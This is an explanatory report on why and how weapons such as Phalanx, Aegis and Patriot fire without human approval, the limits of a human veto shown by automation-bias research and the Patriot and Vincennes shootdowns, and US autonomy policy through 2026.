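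Tanks have the least time. A rocket-propelled grenade can reach about 300 metres per second, so one fired from 100 metres away arrives in under half a second. Someone waiting to press a button would need about half of that just to react, before deciding anything. An active protection system uses radar or heat sensors to detect the grenade and fires a small charge or a burst of pellets to destroy or deflect it. SIPRI examined 17 models, and all of them go from detection to firing without human approval.

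SIPRI also cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers just 90 metres in that time, so the estimate presumably includes other delays, such as establishing a track. The crew can switch the system off but can't usefully supervise an individual shot.

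These are the arrangements for approving each shot:

| System | Typical target | Who approves each shot |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in manual mode | Missiles and aircraft | An operator |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft | Nobody |
| Aegis in normal US use | Aircraft and missiles | The commanding officer or a delegate |
| Aegis in fully automatic mode | Anti-ship missiles | Nobody |
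| C-RAM | Rockets, shells and mortar rounds | An operator |
| Iron Dome | Rockets | An operator or nobody, depending on the mode |
| Active protection on tanks | Anti-tank rockets and missiles | Nobody |

According to CNAS, at least 30 countries have defensive systems with a mode in which people supervise but don't approve each shot, mainly to counter saturation attacks, which involve more missiles or rockets than the operators can handle.

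### When the number of attackers is the problem

If one person has to approve each target separately, the time for each decision is the total time divided by the number of targets. The table gives this time for the stretch between 18.5 and 3.7 kilometres from the ship, and adds a propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second.

| Attackers arriving together | Drones at 50 m/s | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 900 m/s |
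|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 49 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 10 | 30 seconds each | 5 seconds each | 1.6 seconds each |
| 100 | 3 seconds each | 0.5 seconds each | 0.2 seconds each |

A hundred slow drones leave less time per target than one supersonic missile. Attacks on this scale are now common. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. That averages about 170 drones a day, though they tend to arrive in waves.

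But a person can approve firing on a group of drones together. If a hundred approach in formation from enemy territory and no friendly aircraft is in that part of the sky, one decision can cover them all, and the crew has minutes to make it. Because nobody checks each target, a friendly aircraft that strays into the group has less protection. Group approval works much less well when friendly and enemy drones are in the same area.

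Automatic firing also doesn't fully solve the problem of saturation. A Phalanx magazine holds 1,550 rounds. If the gun spent 100 on each drone, it would run out after 15, and even the newer versions take a few minutes to reload. Against fast missiles, it would run out of time before it ran out of rounds. If it needed four seconds for each target, it could deal with three missiles travelling at 300 metres per second, but only one at 900. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* concludes that ships need several layers of defence against saturation attacks, because the gun's range is only a couple of miles.

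Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a recent surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases, some reportedly by coordinated swarms. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, the defence secretary tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". A swift approval process could remove these administrative delays without letting a weapon fire by itself. Many of the flights seem to have raised fears of spying rather than attack, in which case waiting to identify a drone may not put anyone in immediate danger. Because a record of inaction covers only missed dangers, officials would also need to count needless shots to choose a sensible threshold for firing.

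### How closely these weapons resemble a reactor trip

The speed argument holds only if time is short, the system recognizes danger reliably, a mistaken action does much less harm than a missed danger, and nobody can extend the deadline. Active protection on a tank clearly meets the first condition. Automatic ship guns meet it against supersonic missiles and large salvos, but not always against a single slower missile. C-RAM often doesn't meet it, so it can keep a person in the loop.

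A weapon can recognise its target most easily when few harmless objects behave like it. Few objects other than a missile fly towards a ship at 300 metres per second, five metres above the waves. CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI* similarly says that existing systems with limited autonomy are largely predictable because militaries use them against specific kinds of target in uncluttered surroundings. Drones are harder to tell apart from harmless aircraft. A Shahed flies at about the speed of a light aircraft, so a crew that lowers a gun's minimum target speed to include drones may also include light aircraft and helicopters. RTX, the manufacturer of Phalanx, says in *Last line of defense* that the newer version has a camera system that lets operators identify a target visually before firing. This is more useful against a slow drone than a fast missile.

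Crowded skies cause similar trouble for larger systems. The US Army's Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. CNAS (2017) reports, citing an engineer, that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against ballistic missiles. A warhead falling from space is much easier to tell apart from a friendly aircraft than a low-flying cruise missile is.

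Even a ship's gun can fire at the wrong target. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, metallic material that interferes with a missile's radar. NavWeaps reports that a Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett*, operating automatically, fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, about five kilometres away, without injuring anyone.

That mistake did little harm, but others could do far more. Suppose a missed missile would kill 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and the only other possibility is an airliner carrying 300. Counting lives alone, the crew should fire only if the probability of a missile is above 300 / 337, or 89 percent. If the only other possibility is a cloud of chaff with no ship behind it, even a tiny probability of a missile justifies firing. Keeping civilian aircraft out of the area therefore does more to justify an automatic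 gun than making the gun faster does.

On land, these weapons can also endanger people nearby. C-RAM fires explosive bullets that destroy themselves in the air, because the solid ones that Phalanx uses at sea could fall on people. Fragments from a tank's protection system can injure soldiers walking beside it. SIPRI mentions a report that Israel's Trophy system caused no civilian casualties in the 2014 Gaza war, but notes that such systems had seen little combat.

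Once a missile is in the air, the deadline is fixed because nobody on the ship can slow the missile down. Earlier, a commander may have had more choice about how close to sail to a hostile coast or how far out to place other radars.

Even critics of autonomous weapons treat these systems as a special case. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says early air defence guns such as Goalkeeper and Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes such weapons as mostly defensive, often fixed in one place with the operator beside them, and limited to fixed target profiles. These features make it easier to predict what the weapon will hit, but they don't guarantee that the target is hostile.

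The case for full autonomy is much weaker for defensive guns aimed at people. CNAS doubts that these weapons need it, because attackers on foot move slowly enough to leave time to ask for approval. South Korea's Super aEgis II is a sentry gun whose cameras can detect a person up to 3 kilometres away in daylight. Someone running at 5 metres per second would need 10 minutes to cover that distance. SIPRI reports that the gun could originally fire by itself, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The manufacturer added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire, and says that all its current users have chosen this mode.

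## Whether a person with a veto can stop a machine's mistake

An operator who must enter a password before a gun can fire approves the shot, while the crew of a ship whose gun is in automatic mode can only stop it. This kind of veto is the usual safeguard when a machine may act without waiting for approval. It prevents a mistake only if somebody notices what the machine is about to do, understands the situation, doubts the machine and acts in time. A supervisor who completes each of these four steps 90 percent of the time, after succeeding at the earlier ones, stops about 66 percent of the mistakes.

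The deadline is the hardest part, because the machine was allowed to act first on the grounds that people are slow. Suppose a crew needs 30 seconds to decide reliably whether a radar track is a missile, and the gun must fire within 15. A supervisor also has at most 15 seconds to check the gun's decision, including the time it takes to notice that the gun has made one. They can press the stop button in time, but they would have to guess whether the gun is wrong.

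Checking is sometimes easier than deciding, though. C-RAM operators, for example, have only a narrow question to answer. A supervisor may also know something that nobody programmed into the machine, such as which missiles this enemy owns. A few seconds can be enough for a person who already has the relevant knowledge in mind when the alert sounds, but automation tends to leave people with less of that knowledge.

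### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that deals mainly with industrial plants. It starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, such as dealing with a fault that nobody foresaw. These tend to be the hardest tasks, and automating the easy ones takes away the practice that prepared operators for the hard ones.

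Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator will also have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge adds that people who control a plant by hand build a picture of what it is doing. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for that.

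Recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the system, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

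Bainbridge also thought it impossible to watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, in which people watched a pointer that moved in small steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 percent in the second. Those results don't show that the task is impossible, but the double jumps came every couple of minutes on average, while someone supervising reliable automation may wait months for a failure. An alarm can detect the failure instead, though somebody must then notice if the alarm fails.

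Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the supervisor has "an impossible task". If a computer applies precise rules to more information than a person can handle, nobody can confirm in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, yet the designer may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for those decisions.

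A person with a veto may be able to stop a machine's mistake if they have information that the computer lacks. For example, a sailor can't recalculate a missile's track, but might know that an airliner is due. A supervisor who sees only the computer's own output is less likely to catch the mistake.

For failures that develop within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. People who make the speed argument usually leave out this option and compare only a fast machine with a slow person, even though both may be inadequate.

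### Experiments on supervising machines

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment on what they called automation-induced complacency. Twenty-four people used a simplified flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch.

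For half the participants, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 82 percent of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when it was constant. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the gauges did well whether or not the reliability varied.

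So the participants could see the faults, but missed them when they were busy with other tasks and the system's steady behaviour gave them no reason to keep checking. This is a problem for weapons, because a crew under attack is busy and its equipment may have worked without incident for years. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the experiment, it was partly a reasonable way to divide attention, since checking the gauges took time away from steering.

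In a 1995 experiment on how automation affects people's understanding, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants choose driving routes with an expert system at five levels of automation, from no help to full control. The system then failed, and participants had to choose alone. Just after the failure, those who had used full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without help.

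Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Under full automation, participants still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant, most likely because they had stopped working things out for themselves. They lost less understanding at intermediate levels of automation, where they still took part in the decisions. Showing a passive supervisor every fact may therefore not prepare them to use a veto.

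*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes more recent experiments with AI advice. People briefly saw images of simulated targets marked as enemies or civilians. They said from memory which kind one target was, heard a robot's opinion and then decided whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they changed their answer 58 percent of the time in one experiment and 67 percent in another. They were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, so the percentages may not apply to a real crew. Changing their answer was also partly sensible, because they had barely seen the image and may have assumed the robot had seen it better.

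Rosbach and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of time pressure in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their overall accuracy, but in 7 percent of cases bad advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure didn't make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the bad advice when they followed it.

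Warning people about AI errors may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. They averaged 85 percent when the advice was sound, but 73 percent when the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases.

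Supervision can work well when people have time and can examine the evidence themselves. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women (Hernström et al., 2025), radiologists supported by AI found 29 percent more cancers than radiologists working without it, with about the same rate of false alarms and 44 percent less reading. The trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the radiologists' checking. Unlike a missile crew, the radiologists also looked at the original images and had no ten-second deadline.

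### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on 23 March local time). As the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's equipment sent an encrypted request for identification and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired,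 killing both men in the Tornado.

The computer had applied its classification rules correctly, but they were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft were using.

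The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they depended on a radio relay through another battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

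The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore probably have prevented the mistake without identifying the aircraft, by holding fire for part of the minute they had. But the published summary gives no figure for how long they would have had to wait, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting might have killed them. American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

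The other loss followed an attempt to make the system safer. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led a study of the human factors in these accidents, reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had units keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which was meant to give people a second look.

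On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was coordinating the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired at once. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the false target's expected position, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

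*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military's investigation, which took more than 20 months to appear, focused on operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do and may never have known that an aircraft was there. Either way, the standby arrangement failed because an order meant as "prepare" caused the equipment to fire.

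### How much a Patriot operator should have doubted the system

As context for the accidents, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. All nine engagements succeeded or probably succeeded, and the missiles did no damage.

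Patriot fired on a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties, but two of the 11 targets it fired at were friendly. An operator who knew only that the system was about to fire should have put the chance of a mistake at nearly one in five, but the crews were trained to believe almost the opposite.

How accurate a veto has to be depends on how bad a missed missile is compared with a lost aircraft. Suppose supervisors had stopped half of the wrong shots, saving one aircraft. If a missed missile is as bad as a lost aircraft, the veto is worth having only if they block fewer than one in nine of the correct shots. If a missed missile is ten times worse, the limit falls to about one in 90. A missed missile can be worse than a lost aircraft. In 1991 a Patriot with a software timing error failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

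The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by better software, displays and training. It also blamed the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and poor information sharing between air defence units. The British inquiry led to 12 recommendations, and the senior officer who reviewed it added that every aircraft should test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off.

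The quickest change, a cruder one, came after the F/A-18 was lost. The Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The restriction prevented further mistakes by giving up most of the protection. Commanders could hardly have accepted that under heavy attack.

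The Army later taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But by 2017 it hadn't lengthened the training much, and Hawley reports that crews in tests of new software still made similar mistakes, especially when events didn't follow the script. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### Iran Air Flight 655

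On the USS *Vincennes*, people decided to fire, and the computer's data was largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew of the *Vincennes* had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the *Stark* the year before. The crew had intelligence warnings of Iranian action around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The ship had an Aegis system, but the captain himself turned the firing key.

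Aegis recorded the aircraft's track and the operators' use of their consoles. For the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the recordings with what the crew remembered:

| What members of the crew believed | What the investigators found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sent a military code that Iranian F-14s used | It sent only a civilian code |
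| It was descending towards the ship, and had reached about 7,800 feet | It climbed throughout, and was at about 13,000 feet when the ship fired |
| It had accelerated to about 445 knots | It was flying at about 385 knots |
| It had left the normal route and was moving to attack | It was inside its air corridor, about 3 nautical miles from the centre |

The military code probably came from a military aircraft parked at the airport. The sailor responsible for identification had aimed his equipment there when the airliner took off and didn't move it for almost 90 seconds, so it kept picking up replies from the airport after the airliner had left. He announced a possible F-14, and several colleagues treated that as certain.

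The crew had chances to correct the mistake. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. A sailor checked the airline schedule but found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, but the airliner's pilots never answered, probably because they were busy with the climb and air traffic control and weren't listening to the emergency frequency.

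The captain, Will Rogers, had said he would fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without looking at the readout on his own console, which showed it climbing. He later told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt them". This resembles automation bias, except that he trusted people instead of a machine.

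Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, but most of his attention was on the gunboats. One gun had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other had thrown loose equipment around the room. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

The investigators suggested that stress had led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment". In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) cites later work that instead blames too much information and awkward displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude at all.

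Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for displaying how fast altitude was changing. His managers worried about limited space, information overload and the accuracy of the radar. Stress and a poor display could easily have worked together, and no one can tell from the recordings how much each contributed. A display is easier to fix than stress, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, recommended looking into an "ascending" or "descending" label.

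Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that correct altitude information would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship, hadn't answered and was low enough to attack. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. All three were officers judging their own armed forces, and they largely accepted the captain's account of the emergency. Ding notes that other writers blame the captain's aggressive pursuit of the gunboats for part of the time pressure.

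### Why critics and defenders both cite these cases

Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that Aegis had the right altitude and the right code, and that people under stress got both wrong. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin cited the *Vincennes* in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) to argue that a machine could avoid scenario fulfilment. Defenders can also cite Patriot, since none of the nine incoming ballistic missiles did any damage.

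Critics use the same events to argue that human control over such weapons can be nominal. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air defence systems, includes both cases in its chapter on the operator's role in targeting. On this view, the Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire but lacked the training and information to use it well, and the people on the *Vincennes* could not decide properly because the system was complicated and they had little time.

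The *Vincennes* crew misread good data, but an automatic weapon might also have shot down the airliner. Crowe stressed that Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. A rule to fire at anything that approached within a certain range without a friendly military reply would have applied to Flight 655. A rule exempting climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved the passengers, but a commander who feared attack might have rejected it because an attacker can also climb and send a civilian code.

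People had chosen the broad criteria, planned the Tornado's route without considering the Patriot batteries and failed to load the codes. The shootdown therefore doesn't show that machines recognise targets worse than people do. Either a better-informed crew or a better computer with narrower criteria might have caught the error.

Neither case allows a fair comparison between human and machine control, because both cases mixed the two. The veto also failed in both, and nobody keeps a comparable record of the times an operator judged an alert to be wrong and held fire. The accidents are therefore good evidence of how supervision fails, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it does.

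### Making a veto more effective

Crews can decide in advance what should make them hold fire. Fogarty recommended that the Navy develop standard identification criteria for areas with heavy civilian traffic. He also suggested live missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones flew like airliners and sent civilian codes. A crew that had practised on these would have learned to check whether an aircraft was climbing before anyone shouted that it was descending.

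Such practice has to include surprises. American auditors found in 1988 that crews testing Aegis could often work out the direction, timing and type of a threat beforehand. Hawley wants Patriot crews to train on hard cases where the system is wrong. The 1993 flight simulator results support him, since people checked the automation better when its reliability varied. But Bainbridge warned against deliberately making working equipment fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it, a problem that simulated failures avoid. She suggested that operators in industrial plants keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

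A second opinion helps only if it comes from separate evidence. Two people who each miss 20 percent of mistakes will together miss only 4 percent if their errors are independent, but still 20 percent if the second repeats the first. Three other members of the *Vincennes* crew supported the report that Flight 655 was descending, but investigators couldn't tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

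The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, had better evidence. Its crew was tracking the same aircraft and saw it climbing. The captain judged that it was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere, while some of his crew shouted that it was an airliner. None of this reached Rogers in time. A supervisor with one minute to decide can't go looking for such information, so someone must already be sending it.

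Holding fire should also be easy to do and understand. Commanders meant the Patriot standby mode as a safe pause, but ending the pause also released the missile. If the equipment had required separate commands to prepare a launcher and to fire, the tactical director's order would have been harmless. Crews also need to know how long they can wait before they lose the chance to intercept. With a countdown, the crew that shot down the Tornado might have checked the track again before firing.

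Many of these improvements depend on decisions made before a weapon reaches its crew. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by then. The group wants a certification process that would open design choices to review before the Pentagon awards a contract. Jaffe's experience supports the idea. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the written requirements for the Aegis software and then met the designers once, for a few hours.

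Hawley still thinks a high degree of automation is necessary against saturation attacks by ballistic missiles. Even with a good veto, supervisors can do more in such attacks by setting narrow criteria beforehand than by trying to stop individual shots.

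## How military doctrine extends the argument from defence to attack

Phalanx and Patriot fire at things that seem to be attacking, so the attacker determines how quickly they must respond. American policy makes it easier to approve weapons that only respond to apparent attacks. In 2026, however, the Pentagon adopted doctrine that uses speed as a reason for autonomy in targeting generally, including in attacks that American forces start.

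The basic policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions, but leaves out mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles.

### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may find and rank candidates, time the shot and home in on the target by itself. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A missile that an operator sends at three tanks on a screen is therefore semi-autonomous,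 while one that searches a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

An autonomous weapon counts as "operator-supervised" if its design lets a person stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This standard is hard to meet for a gun like Phalanx, because its supervisor is more likely to prevent the next mistaken burst than to stop the current one.

The directive requires all these weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously without a person in the loop for each attack.

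Even specialists misread American policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that it does not. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, contrary to a number of news reports, the policy does not ban autonomous weapons either.

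The main safeguard is the two-stage senior review. Before development, three top officials check that the weapon can finish its attacks within the period and area the commander intends, and that it will otherwise stop or request operator input. These limits are important for a weapon that searches for targets, because a commander who sees an empty road at noon knows little about who will be on it at three. Before fielding, the officials must also verify that tests were realistic, that operators understand the weapon's limits, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways.

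The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". That need might be a war expected in six months, regardless of how many seconds an operator has to act. In the Department of Defense's 2012 edition, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent.

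### The exemption for urgent defence

Supervised weapons that defend people against time-critical or saturation attacks can skip the senior review, but they still need testing, training and a legal review. This exemption is the closest the directive comes to the reasoning behind a reactor trip, but the two differ in several ways:

| | Reactor protection | Exempted defensive weapon |
|---|---|---|
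| Reason for acting without approval | The fault may develop faster than operators can respond | The attack is time-critical or involves too many targets |
| How short the deadline must be | Typically under 30 minutes | The directive gives no figure |
| Whether a person may cancel the action | Normally not, while the signal persists | Yes, the design must allow it |
| Result of a mistaken action | A needless shutdown | The weapon may destroy something harmless |

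The most important missing figure is the time operators would need, which British inspectors estimate cautiously and compare with the deadline. The directive doesn't define "time-critical" or require developers to make this comparison, so a weapon could qualify even if its crew would usually have time to approve each shot.

The 2012 exemption covered crewed platforms and staffed installations, and barred weapons from selecting people as targets. The Department of Defense now limits the targets to "materiel", meaning equipment, but has widened the exemption in other ways. A weapon defending a base no longer has to be at the base, so its supervisor may be too far away to disable it physically.

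The 2023 edition also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This clause doesn't mention time-critical attacks or people at risk. If a robot boat's gun fails to fire when it should, the navy may lose a boat, but a mistaken shot could kill the crew of a fishing vessel, since a vessel counts as equipment even with people on board. The speed argument holds only when missing a danger is much worse than acting by mistake, which is usually not the case here.

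### The 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but not public, so outsiders know about it mainly from a Bloomberg report, which NDTV also carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions. It envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this crosses the line between levels 5 and 6, and perhaps goes further, because people monitoring a system may not have enough time to veto its actions. The chapter also claims that speed may require "completely autonomous systems", and gives adversaries' advances in AI as a second reason.

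The doctrine also warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the document doesn't provide. It says the military must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation can't replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

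A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so the statement can be consistent with the doctrine. But a Phalanx in automatic mode does select and strike targets, so the statement is true only if "AI" excludes older systems that follow fixed rules. The directive also doesn't require the practice the official described.

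Missing a deadline has different consequences in attack than in defence. Suppose a drone spots a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, and the nearest American missile needs six minutes to reach it. Somebody has to decide within four minutes whether to fire. If they miss that deadline, the launcher escapes, whereas a ship's crew that takes too long to decide when defending itself may die.

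The threshold for firing therefore tends to be higher. Suppose an escaped launcher would kill five people on average, and the vehicle might instead be a bus carrying 20. Counting lives alone, the attackers should fire only if the probability of a launcher is above 20 / 25, or 80 percent. If they have an even chance of finding the launcher again before it fires, the expected deaths from waiting are halved and the threshold rises to 89 percent.

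Many targets, such as buildings, don't move, so there is usually time to check them before a strike. Bloomberg's report mentions a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon is investigating it. Some targeting experts hope that more automation could help fix targeting problems, for instance by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

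### The order to update Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gives the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days (until 3 September) to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 edition is still the latest available. The Pentagon might have finished a new version without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

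The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for systems that are reliable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which would be compatible with a human on the loop. The memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to drop the human judgement standard or the senior review. It also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but the delays it identifies are in buying and adopting AI, and it says almost nothing about how quickly a weapon must fire.

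A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might deliberately trigger such accidents to turn an ally against hosting American forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee's defence bill would also require the Pentagon to update the directive, and a Senate version is more detailed. It is uncertain whether the rules will survive in the final law.

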